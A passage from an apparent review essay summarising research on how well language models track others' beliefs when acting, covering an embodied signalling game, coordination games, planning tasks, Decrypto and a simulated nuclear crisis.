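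Models have more ways to fail when they must also control a body. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) put two AI characters in a room with two boxes, one containing money. One character knew which box held the money and had to guide the other towards or away from it through movement, gaze, facial expressions and occasional remarks. Most of the 11 vision-language models failed to send clear signals, and their partners failed to use the signals they got. A program with a built-in component for tracking beliefs succeeded in every condition.

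Some of these failures had little to do with reasoning about other minds. Three of the models hardly moved their characters, and several mostly favoured one box regardless of where the money was. Yan and colleagues tested only models with up to 14 billion parameters, so their results are poor evidence about larger ones.

### When answering and acting come apart

Sometimes a model has the knowledge it needs but doesn't use it because nothing prompts it to. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an example from Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Taking turns is a fair solution. GPT-4 could say so when asked, but didn't take turns when it played. This is probably also why reminding models what the person knows helped on SimpleToM.

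A reminder can't help much with the other demands of acting. Slater and colleagues' tasks require a model to find a sequence of moves that meets every goal at once, and one careless move can undo a goal already met. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could usually say what a character would believe after such a sequence, but often couldn't produce one. This looks more like a difficulty with planning than with reasoning about minds, although planning can't be the whole problem, since Sonnet did better when the beliefs were true. GPT-5 could both predict the beliefs and produce the moves, so the gap isn't inherent to language models.

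The failures in Decrypto are more worrying for anyone who wants to use models in groups, because they involve private information. An assistant that knows about someone's salary or surprise party has to keep track of who else knows. Story questions rarely test this, since the model has no secrets that its answers could reveal.

Newer models can predict opponents fairly well during live play. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played rival powers in simulated nuclear crises and predicted each other's moves every turn, on a scale where full nuclear war counted as 1,000. Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression, and the models were sometimes badly wrong at the most important moments. Average scores don't show this kind of error, whether they come from games or from story tests.
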